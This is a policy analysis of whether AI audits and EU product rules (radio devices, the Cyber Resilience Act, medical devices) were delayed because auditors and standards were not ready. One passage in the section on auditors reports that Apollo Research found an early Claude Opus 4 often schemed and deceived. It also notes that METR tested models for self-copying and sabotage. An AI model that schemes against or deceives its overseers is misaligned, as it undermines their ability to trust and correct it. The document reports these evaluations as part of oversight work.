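Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest models, ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He did not cite a lack of auditors. He came closest to claiming unreadiness when he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still developing. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill over fears that it would harm innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

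After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate such models. In their June 2025 report, they recommended third-party assessment. They argued that publishing information helps only as far as the developer understands its own model, and that outsiders without commercial ties can find what the developer has missed.

### An audit set for 2030, then dropped

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added a yearly audit, starting in 2030. People who commented on the experts' draft had explicitly raised readiness, saying that there was no mature group of outside evaluators, no standards for evaluation, and no access to the models. The committee's staff accepted this as a reason to delay audits but not to forgo them. They called the wait a "four-year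 runway" and wrote that governments should encourage new markets that serve the public good when economic forces don't.

Four years was a generous amount of time to find enough auditors. The duty applied only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $100 million a year. If ten companies qualified and each audit took six people three months, the audits would require 180 person-months of work a year, or fifteen full-time auditors. If that estimate is four times too low, the state would need sixty. They would still be hard to find, because they need to understand both AI and auditing, and the developers pay well for the same people.

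The lack of standards mattered less under SB 53 than under SB 1047 because the auditor would have checked a company against its own published protocol. A company could write a vague protocol, so the committee also asked auditors to judge whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions.

Postponing the audit requirement did not improve auditors' access to models, because developers control that access. The July text would have solved this problem by requiring developers to give auditors all the information they needed.

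Business groups opposed the audits on other grounds. At the committee's hearing on 16 July, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce set cost aside and said that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers". Daylami thought a "cottage industry" of auditors would not improve safety. That objection doesn't depend on the supply of auditors, so it would be just as strong in 2030. It has some merit for tests of a model's abilities, where outsiders start with less knowledge, but less for checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised. Investors still want financial audits, even though companies know their own finances better than their accountants do.

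By early September legislators had removed the audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million a year. When Wiener described the changes to the committee on 11 September, he did not include the removal of the audits, and nobody at the hearing asked about them, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups sponsoring the bill, said the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

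The public record shows that opponents got the audit requirement removed, but not which argument persuaded the negotiators. A shortage of auditors in 2025 is a poor explanation, because the requirement's 2030 start date already allowed for it. Removing the requirement also eliminated the reason to build up the supply of auditors by then.

Newsom signed SB 53 later that month. The law requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic praised the bill for applying the principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. The committee's staff had used the same phrase in July to argue for audits. Without audits, verification depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and the attorney general's power to sue over false statements. Transformer's *California's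 latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation looked even weaker once the audit requirement was removed.

California legislators have also proposed separate bills to prepare for audits. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, auditors would enrol with the state and describe their procedures in enough detail for others to assess them. Another bill, SB 813, would create a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Bills like these address a shortage directly, while a later start date only gives others time to address it.

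### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill covering the largest developers, also began with an audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced required companies to hire third-party auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, but that the final law does not require audits.

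In July 2025, the California committee's staff wrongly wrote that New York had passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, and cited this as a reason to add one to SB 53. Daylami, a lobbyist with an obvious interest in the matter, correctly told the committee that the version New York had passed did not require audits. The staff's footnote links to an earlier amendment of the bill, which probably explains the mistake.

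In New York, too, the public argument was about whether companies could comply and how compliance would affect business. In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed the EU's code of practice, the RAISE Act's sponsors said the claim that compliance was impossible "was always a lie", according to the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025). The signatures were good evidence that these companies could write safety plans and assess their models' risks, but weaker evidence that they could undergo yearly audits, which the code does not require.

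The RAISE Act had already lost its audits before its best-known weakening. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with almost the same wording as California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) described this as a rewrite at the behest of wealthy and powerful AI developers. Legislators won some changes back before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors celebrated a win over millions of dollars in lobbying. Amendments in 2026 narrowed the law to fewer developers, lowered the penalties and moved enforcement to 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The aim was to match California, which had already dropped its audits.

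Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The one-year gap makes sense even if auditors are ready, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed its safety policy needs a period in which the company was supposed to follow it. By the same reasoning, California could have started audits in 2027, one year after SB 53 took effect. Illinois legislators gave the market about eighteen months after the signing, while the California committee had proposed four and a half years.

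### Hiring auditors before the standards exist

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, accepted outside audits that no law required. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they had signed a White House agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

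In December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that board reviews are also set for January.

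Readiness claims assume the opposite order, in which the standards come first, then the auditors, then the duty. Hiring can work in this order because an auditor can spend January learning how the company works and begin checking once the standards exist. This also undercuts the idea that the largest developers needed until 2030 to find an auditor.

However, the order threatens the auditor's independence. A company that has just hired an auditor will be tempted to ask it for advice on new controls, and the auditor would then be checking its own advice. For this reason, US law has barred the auditors of listed companies from designing their clients' financial information systems since 2002. The Accord is voluntary, so its signatories can also choose an undemanding auditor.

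Two people who run or work for audit firms made that criticism within six weeks of the signing. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) called the unanswered question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole". In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argued that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the accredited services it discusses. The argument still holds, because a customer who can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and prefers a clean result, will choose the cheaper, superficial one.

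### What auditors could do in 2025 and 2026

Two kinds of organisation were already doing parts of the work. Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Commercial firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN check companies' security and management against published standards. In January 2025, for example, Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. The research groups know AI models well but have little practice in auditing a whole company, while the commercial firms have that practice but much less experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon.

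Some of the published reviews were substantial:

- Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 with the finished model, and wrote that further training had largely fixed the problem.
- METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and judged it unlikely to cause a catastrophe through automating AI research, copying itself or sabotage. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR had to take those answers on trust, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.
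- In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, including passages that Anthropic had kept from the public. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed part of the reasoning.

In each case the company chose whom to invite and what to show them. Apollo's advice was useful because Anthropic listened and published it, which another company might not have done. None of the reviews was an audit of the whole company, such as a check on whether it had followed its safety policy throughout the year.

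*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such audits. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's review of GPT-5 would rank near the bottom of such a scale, since METR had a few weeks of access and took some facts on trust.

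Auditors are ready to do some audits but not others. If audits are graded by level, legislators could require the lowest level now and a higher one when the methods exist. They would then have to justify delaying only the audits that auditors can't yet do.

### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

The case against early audits is that weak ones can do harm. The public, investors and officials may relax because an auditor has approved a company. The company may also benefit in court, since California's expert group expected verified good practice to reduce a developer's liability. Once undemanding audits are normal, the companies and auditors that profit from them will defend them. These problems are worse if the company chooses and pays its auditor, because a strict auditor then risks losing the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on this payment arrangement and the alternatives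 to it. One well-known alternative is for a regulator to assign the auditor and charge the company.

The opposing argument is that firms won't train auditors unless developers have to buy audits. Audit firms responded quickly to the Accord, which supports this argument, although writing an opinion article is much easier than assembling a team that can test a frontier model.

New York City's experience with hiring software gives some support to both sides. The city required employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year. Officials postponed enforcement twice, until July 2023, while they wrote the detailed rules. Audit firms appeared, but when researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. A missing report did not prove a violation, because employers could decide for themselves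 whether the law covered their tool, and having more auditors would not have changed that.

Financial audits were also required before auditors were ready. When Congress began requiring audited accounts in the 1930s from companies that sold shares to the public, the profession had no formal auditing standards. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory that didn't exist, which its auditor had never gone to inspect. The profession made such inspections standard practice the next year. The early audits misled investors, but their failure led to the standard. Learning from failed audits would be much worse if what they missed was a dangerous AI model.

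A weak audit is most harmful when readers mistake it for a strong one. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to state what they saw, what they took on trust and who paid them, and by having someone inspect the auditors. The July text of SB 53 included penalties for auditors, but capped them at $10,000, which is small next to the fee for a large audit. With such safeguards, starting early with a modest audit seems better than waiting, particularly as access to the models won't improve by itself. The evidence is still thin, because by December 2026 no US law had yet made a frontier developer undergo a yearly outside audit.

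### Colorado's changing start date

Colorado's AI Act does not require outside audits, but it is a useful test of how much readiness matters in decisions about AI rules. The 2024 law covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers and the businesses that use their systems must take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The businesses must also run a risk management programme and assess the systems' impact.

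The standards the law relied on already existed. A business could base its programme on ISO/IEC 42001 or on the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, both published in 2023. The attorney general had not issued the detailed rules that the law allowed, but the duties did not depend on them. Some small businesses probably did need more time to prepare.

Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations about its burden on business and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025 and tried again in a special session that August. Talks between technology companies, consumer groups and others broke down, largely over who should be liable for discrimination. The sponsor then cut the bill so that it only moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

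The new date fell a few weeks after the legislature's next regular session ended, so legislators had one more chance to rewrite the law, and they changed it again in 2026. The date was not tied to any document or tool that a business was waiting for.

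## Security rules for connected devices with late standards

Three years before EU legislators postponed the high-risk AI rules, the Commission postponed security rules for wireless devices that connect to the internet, such as phones, baby monitors and smartwatches. In both cases, standards from CEN and CENELEC were late. The Commission had adopted the device rules in October 2021 as Delegated Regulation 2022/30. They required makers to protect networks and personal data and, if a device could transfer money, to protect its users against fraud. The Commission moved the start date once, from 1 August 2024 to 1 August 2025.

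### One extra year for wireless devices

The Commission did not ask CEN and CENELEC for the standards until August 2022, nine months after it adopted the rules. It wanted them by 30 September 2023, which would have left manufacturers ten months to use them. The two bodies then asked for at least nine more months. That would have moved the deadline to the end of June 2024 at the earliest, a month before the rules were due to apply, and the Commission would still have had to review the standards and cite them.

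The Commission gave its reasons in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023). It said the subject was very complex and nobody had written harmonised standards on it for these devices before. Using the standards was voluntary, but it said complying without them would be "very cumbersome".

The argument from late standards was stronger here than it later was for most high-risk AI. A provider of hiring software can check its own system with or without a standard, but the maker of a wireless device could do so only if it applied cited standards. Otherwise it needed an assessment by a notified body. If the Commission had kept the original date, every maker of a covered device would have needed one at once.

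The draft postponement drew 45 replies, 36 from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents wanted the security rules urgently, and some laboratories said they were already prepared, but other respondents asked for a longer delay. The European Commission replied in the memorandum attached to the regulation that the extension matched the standards bodies' request and that there were "no justified reasons to go beyond" it. It correctly added that manufacturers remained free to comply early, though this didn't help people who bought devices from companies that waited.

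The claim that the standards would not be ready in time came from the bodies that were late in writing them, and most of the people who commented on it worked in the industry that would get the extra time. Experts from the member states unanimously endorsed the delay, and the claim proved correct. The Commission did not cite the standards until January 2025, six months after the original start date.

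### Standards cited with gaps

CEN and CENELEC produced three standards, EN 18031-1, -2 and -3, which deal with networks, personal data and fraud respectively. The Commission cited them in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), dated 28 January, but with restrictions. A manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity for the parts that the Commission did not accept. Two of the restrictions show how this works:

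- Passwords. The standards let a device's owner choose not to set a password. A maker that allows this gets no presumption of conformity on that point.
- Software updates for devices that handle money. EN 18031-3 lists four ways to secure an update, based on digital signatures, secure communication, access control or another method. The European Commission (2025) found that none of them was enough alone to protect financial assets, because the test criteria did not deal properly with the risk of a false identity.

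Makers whose products fall under a restriction need a type-examination certificate from a notified body, according to *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard* by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute that follows foreign market rules for exporters. Other makers can declare conformity themselves.

The extra year produced standards that were good enough for many devices but not for all. The Commission accepted what was usable and sent the remaining cases to outside assessors, though it could have rejected the standards or postponed the rules again until CEN and CENELEC had fixed the faults. The Commission could also cite the AI standards in part in the same way.

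### After the rules began

The rules started on 1 August 2025, as the Commission confirmed in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026). The Commission did not postpone them a second time.

There is little evidence of serious trouble afterwards. Germany's main industry federation, BDI (2026), wrote in February that having to use notified bodies where standards are missing had "already led to severe delays" under the radio equipment law. It gave no figures, named no delayed or withdrawn product, and made the claim while arguing for postponing another law. BDI may still be right about some devices, such as those that handle payments.

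A month later, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the German electronics makers' association ZVEI, also warned of bottlenecks, but its example was medical devices. ZVEI's members make many of the products that the radio rules cover, so the association would probably have mentioned a serious shortage. When the Commission asked for comments on repealing the radio rules in the winter of 2025–26, it received 19 replies. The questions in them were mainly about the move to the next law and the future of the standards.

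The Commission will repeal the rules on 11 December 2027, 28 months after they began to apply, because the Cyber Resilience Act will then cover the same risks. It also plans to remove the EN 18031 standards from its list of cited standards.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, is much broader. It covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network, including door locks, browsers and industrial controllers. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. In February 2025 the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for 41 standards, and most of them are behind schedule.

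| Standards | Number | Original deadline | Deadline after the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles and handling of vulnerabilities | 2 | 30 August 2026 | About the end of November 2026 |
| Particular products, such as routers and password managers | 26 | 30 October 2026 | About the end of January 2027 |
| General security features, such as access protection | 13 | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged |

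The Commission first planned to extend the deadlines by two months, citing "procedural and technical complexities" in its *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026), published in July. The final decision, on 10 November, added three months, according to *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an overview by the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. By then, the first of the draft's new deadlines had already passed.

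The Cyber Resilience Act's dates did not change, and *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated them in July. *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the first duty had begun on schedule on 11 September 2026. Since then manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first report due within 24 hours. They can do this without a harmonised standard, but they need somewhere to send the report, and in June ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was building and testing a platform for that. Legislators had therefore scheduled the duty that depended least on standards first, which they did not do for logging or documentation in the AI Act.

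By late November the standards bodies had published only the general principles and a vocabulary. In *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission called the principles standard a signal that the framework was "becoming operational". But IBF Solutions reports that there are no plans to cite it in the Official Journal, so following it will not create a presumption of conformity. Of the general standards due in 2026, only the one on handling vulnerabilities is likely to create one.

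The product standards matter more because they determine who checks a product. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) explains that makers of "important" products in the lower of two risk classes, such as routers and operating systems, may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or an official alternative. Otherwise they will probably need a notified body to assess them. ZVEI estimates that this affects about 21 per cent of its members' digital products. About 65 per cent are in the basic category, which makers can assess themselves without any standard.

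These product standards were fairly advanced. ETSI put 17 drafts into its approval process in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). If the standards bodies deliver at the end of January 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite the standards, as it did with the AI Act's quality management standard, manufacturers will have about seven months to use them, compared with the six that makers of wireless devices had. This estimate assumes no further delays and no restrictions, but the experience with EN 18031 suggests that some restrictions are likely.

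The Commission did not change the law's dates, so each extra month spent drafting the standards leaves manufacturers a month less to prepare.

The Commission also started early on the supply of assessors. According to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), it expects member states to have enough notified bodies, as these assessors are called, by the end of 2026, almost a year before the main duties begin. The states plan to rely on accreditation, in which an official body checks an assessor's competence. Where the standards for this don't exist yet, the Commission was suggesting other documents. ENISA had published a list of the skills assessors need. Some participants still expected manufacturers to compete for notified bodies, partly because makers of basic products might also want an outside check.

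### Calls to postpone the Cyber Resilience Act

Several industry associations have asked for a later start, though the published requests come mainly from German manufacturers:

- BDI and ZVEI want at least 36 months between the citation of the relevant standards and the day the law applies.
- The German machine-tool makers' association wants two more years for its members, until the end of 2029, in VDW's *Positionspapier Cyber Resilience Act*.
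- Machinery makers asked for a delay to a different law in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). They wanted its cybersecurity rules to start on the same day as the Cyber Resilience Act, again because standards were missing.

If that last request were granted, any later postponement of the Cyber Resilience Act would do more damage, because the machinery rules would probably be delayed too.

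The calls continued into 2026, but it is hard to show that support for them had grown. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, BDI had already asked for a 36-month period after the standards are ready for the EU's digital rules in general. It made the same demand for laws whose standards were at very different stages, so the demand does not depend much on how late any one set is. By contrast, the mechanical engineering association VDMA saw many good points in the Act, and its *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* (2024) asked the Commission to request the standards early.

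If the wait had been 36 months from citation of the standard, the radio rules would never have applied. The Commission cited EN 18031 in January 2025, so the wait would have ended in January 2028, several weeks after the date when the Commission will repeal the rules. With the same wait and citation in April 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would start to apply in April 2030.

Existing products are a real difficulty for manufacturers, because the Act applies to every unit sold from December 2027, even if the model is years old. ZVEI cites a chip maker with about 80,000 models that could not redesign them all in time. But finished standards would not solve this. ZVEI proposes exempting products with no relevant security risk, which it says would cover about 60,000 of those models. Legislators could narrow the law's scope in this way without moving the date.

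As a narrower alternative, BDI and ZVEI also proposed that, if the date stays, manufacturers assess the affected products themselves until the standards arrive. This fits the readiness claim much better than a general delay, because the security duties would begin on time and only the outside check would come later. But until then, no outsider would check products that legislators had singled out as riskier than most. The Commission could limit that risk by ending the arrangement on a fixed date and asking national authorities to inspect a sample of those products.

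### Comparison with the high-risk AI rules

| | Wireless devices | Cyber Resilience Act | High-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards needed | Three | 41 | Ten subject areas |
| Delay to the law | 12 months | None by November 2026 | 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for AI in products |
| Progress when the Commission or legislators set the new dates | Unfinished, with a request for at least nine more months | Two approved but not yet published, at least 17 product drafts in the approval process | One almost ready to cite, two drafts at public enquiry |
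| Repeated extension | No | Only for drafting, from two months to three | Not known before December 2027 |

Drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act moved faster than the AI drafts, although the Act needs far more standards. ETSI's product drafts reached public enquiry about 18 months after the Commission's request, while the first AI draft took 29 months. The cybersecurity drafters had much more to start from. According to IBF Solutions, the new standards draw on EN 18031 and on IEC 62443, an established series on the security of industrial control systems. The AI committee, JTC 21, had less settled practice to write down, so its missed deadlines are weaker evidence of poor management than similar delays would be in cybersecurity.

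The length of the radio delay also had a clearer basis than that of the AI delay. CEN and CENELEC said roughly how much more time they needed, and the Commission added a few months for its own review and for manufacturers to adapt. For AI, legislators took the latest dates the Commission had proposed, while the standards bodies were still aiming for late 2026. One extension was enough for wireless devices, but that case involved three standards with a known amount of work left, so it is a poor guide to whether one extension will be enough for high-risk AI.

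## Medical devices and the shortage of certification bodies in the EU

Late standards put makers of connected devices at risk of needing outside assessments, while makers of medical devices faced a shortage of notified bodies, the organisations that carry out such assessments. In March 2023 EU legislators gave makers of existing medical devices up to four years and seven months more to get new certificates, provided they applied to a notified body and signed a contract with it by set dates.

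### Why existing devices needed new certificates

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers. EU legislators adopted it in 2017, after a scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP. French inspectors found in 2010 that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone, and by then hundreds of thousands of women had its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, but it announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence.

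In the MDR, legislators demanded better clinical evidence, unannounced inspections and closer supervision of notified bodies. They also cancelled the notified bodies' old designations, so each body had to apply again and pass an inspection by a team that included experts from other EU countries. The process took 842 days on average, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

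The new requirements also applied to devices already on the market. A pacemaker on sale since 2010 got only a transition period, which ended on 26 May 2024 at the latest. By then, its maker and thousands of others needed new certificates from a small group of newly approved bodies. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an older high-risk system can stay exempt for as long as its design doesn't change.

### The postponements of 2020 and 2023

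The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020. In April 2020 legislators postponed this by one year because of the Covid-19 pandemic, not a shortage of notified bodies. They kept May 2024 as the end of the transition period for older devices, but manufacturers gained another year to renew certificates under the old law, which probably added to the later rush. Of the 21,376 old certificates due to expire from January 2023 onwards, about 80 per cent would expire in the last five months before the deadline.

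By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission concluded that the 36 designated bodies could not handle the work in time and that patients might lose access to devices. It also wrote that many manufacturers were not sufficiently prepared. This is a separate problem from the shortage of notified bodies, because an unprepared manufacturer may have started late.

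Parliament's health committee told the Commission in late 2022 that a deferral was "inevitable" and should depend on the risk class of the device, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*. The Commission proposed the extension on 6 January 2023 without an impact assessment, citing urgency. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 15 March. They also waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally get to examine a proposal, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)10* (2023).

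### How real the shortage was

In November 2022 notified bodies estimated that at their current pace they would issue about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, a forecast the Commission cited in its proposal. The notified bodies had issued 6,978 by the end of February 2024 and 8,900 by the end of June. The forecast was a little low but accurate about the scale of the problem. New certificates don't always replace old ones one for one, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of about 13,000.

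The figures come from the *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a Commission-funded survey of notified bodies by the Austrian National Public Health Institute. The institute and two consultancies have repeated the survey about every two months since 2023, and in most rounds every notified body has answered. Notified bodies had issued 224 certificates by February 2021 and 1,069 by April 2022. The table shows the running totals since then.

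| Date | Notified bodies in the survey | Applications | Signed contracts | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 12,125 | 7,970 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,704 | 12,324 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,594 | 18,476 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 31,902 | 20,698 | 18,010 |

The 53 bodies include one that assesses only diagnostic tests, which have their own law. The other columns cover only the MDR. Some bodies changed how they counted during these years, so small changes in the figures mean little.

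More bodies did not lead to much faster certification. Members of Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, issue about four fifths of all MDR certificates. They issued 4,810 in 2024 and 4,270 in 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

The remaining backlog is harder to measure than it appears from the table. By February 2026, 9,724 of the applications were requests to change an existing certificate, which leaves about 22,200. Notified bodies had issued 9,664 first-time certificates and refused 989 applications, so up to 11,500 applications may still have been open. In the previous year they issued about 2,350 first-time certificates. At that pace, clearing 11,500 applications would take almost five years, and the last transition period ends in less than three. Fewer applications are subject to the deadline, because some manufacturers withdrew theirs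 and others applied for new devices, which have no old certificate to replace. Even so, another request for more time seems quite possible.

The survey also contains evidence that the manufacturers caused much of the delay:

- In February 2026 only 14 of the 52 bodies for medical devices reported that more than half of the files they received were complete.
- When bodies refused an application, they gave insufficient resources as a reason 30 times, an incomplete application 131 times and a device outside their scope 156 times.
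- In 65 per cent of cases, the body and the manufacturer signed a contract within two months of the application.
- In an earlier round of the survey, bodies attributed 58 per cent of the processing time to the manufacturer and 42 per cent to themselves, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

The notified bodies supplied all these numbers, and they have an obvious reason to blame their customers. A body with no free staff may also turn companies away before they formally apply, and the survey doesn't count those cases.

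Certification has not become quicker either. In the earlier survey, 51 per cent of bodies usually took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system. By February 2026 the share had risen to 62 per cent, and fewer bodies finished within a year. When the body also had to examine the product, 41 per cent took longer than 18 months.

The claim that there were too few assessors was therefore true in 2023, but the shortage was only part of the explanation. If half the files arrive incomplete, extra assessors will spend much of their time asking for missing documents.

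### How the 2023 extension worked

Legislators did not simply move the deadline. They let a manufacturer keep selling an older device under its old certificate if it met these conditions:

1. By 26 May 2024 it had set up a quality management system that followed the MDR and had applied to a notified body to certify the device or a replacement for it.
2. By 26 September 2024 it had signed a contract with that body.
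3. The device still complied with the old law, its design and purpose had not changed significantly, and it posed no unacceptable risk to health or safety.

Manufacturers of the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and most other implants, then had until 31 December 2027 to get the new certificate. Makers of lower-risk devices such as hearing aids had until 31 December 2028. If an old certificate had already expired when the extension became law, the manufacturer generally qualified for the extra time only if it had signed a contract before the expiry date or a national authority had made an exception.

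Suppose two makers of hip implants had old certificates that ran until 26 May 2024. One applied that month, signed a contract in September and can sell its existing implant until the end of 2027 while the notified body examines it. The other never applied, so it had to stop supplying the implant when its certificate ran out. A general extension would have given both companies the same three and a half years. Medtech Insight's *EU Regulatory Round-Up, September 2024* (2024) reported that manufacturers also had to take older devices off the market if they had no written agreement by 26 September on who would supervise them.

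The conditions were easy to check because applications and contracts carry dates, so no authority had to judge how hard a company had tried. The Commission said the conditions were meant to limit the extra time to devices that manufacturers intended to bring under the new law. Manufacturers could also apply for a replacement device, so that nobody had to certify a product that was about to be discontinued.

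Manufacturers responded to the deadlines. They filed 5,793 applications between the end of February and the end of June 2024, about twice as many as in the previous four months. Signed contracts rose from 12,324 in February to 17,729 in October.

However, an application was weak evidence of effort. Nobody checked the new quality management systems at that stage, because the Commission treated an application as implicit confirmation that the manufacturer had one. The number of notified bodies reporting that less than a quarter of files were complete rose from 17 in February 2024 to 23 in June. This may be partly because the June survey included five more bodies, but some manufacturers also seem to have rushed in incomplete applications to meet the deadline.

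The design also had two gaps. First, legislators did not treat companies that had tried to comply before 2023 differently from those that had waited, and a company that had done nothing since 2017 still had 14 months to apply after the law changed. Second, they set no further milestone after September 2024, such as a date for submitting a complete file, so a manufacturer with a signed contract could slow down again until 2027 or 2028.

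### What the delay prevented and what it cost

Without the extension, manufacturers of thousands of devices would have lost the right to sell them in May 2024. The number of patients this would have affected is hard to estimate, because hospitals could have switched to other products in only some cases.

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on reform, acknowledges that there were still shortages and withdrawals of critical devices once the new laws applied. More than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Some of these products may have been old or unprofitable. If a company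 drops a product because certification costs too much, a later deadline only postpones its decision.

Patients bear the risk of the delay when they receive a device that nobody has examined under the stricter rules. The old system could miss serious faults in products other than breast implants. DePuy's ASR hip implants carried the CE mark, but the company recalled them in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The 2023 extension involved no systematic safety check of the older devices. It relied on notified bodies to continue their surveillance and on national authorities to end the extra time for any device they found dangerous.

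The Commission based its case for the extension on the visible risk of shortages and did not estimate how much harm the extension might allow. Its later evaluation of the MDR found that patients were benefiting from safer and better devices, which implies that people lose something when the rules start later. But it also found that uneven clinical evidence made it harder to show that the safety objectives were being met.

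### Whether manufacturers waited for the next extension

Some manufacturers probably put off applying for certification. In October 2022 they had 19 months left before the deadline, and certification often takes 13 to 18 months. A company that had not yet applied was nearly too late, yet there were far fewer applications than expiring certificates. Such a company may have expected more time or failed to find a notified body. The pandemic had also disrupted inspections and clinical studies. The rush of applications in 2024 shows that a deadline with consequences made companies apply, but it doesn't show why they hadn't applied earlier.

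EU legislators also extended the transition periods for diagnostic tests in 2022, citing the pandemic, and again in 2024, citing legal certainty and possible market disruption. The periods now end between 2027 and 2029. A company looking at this record could reasonably conclude that the next deadline will move too.

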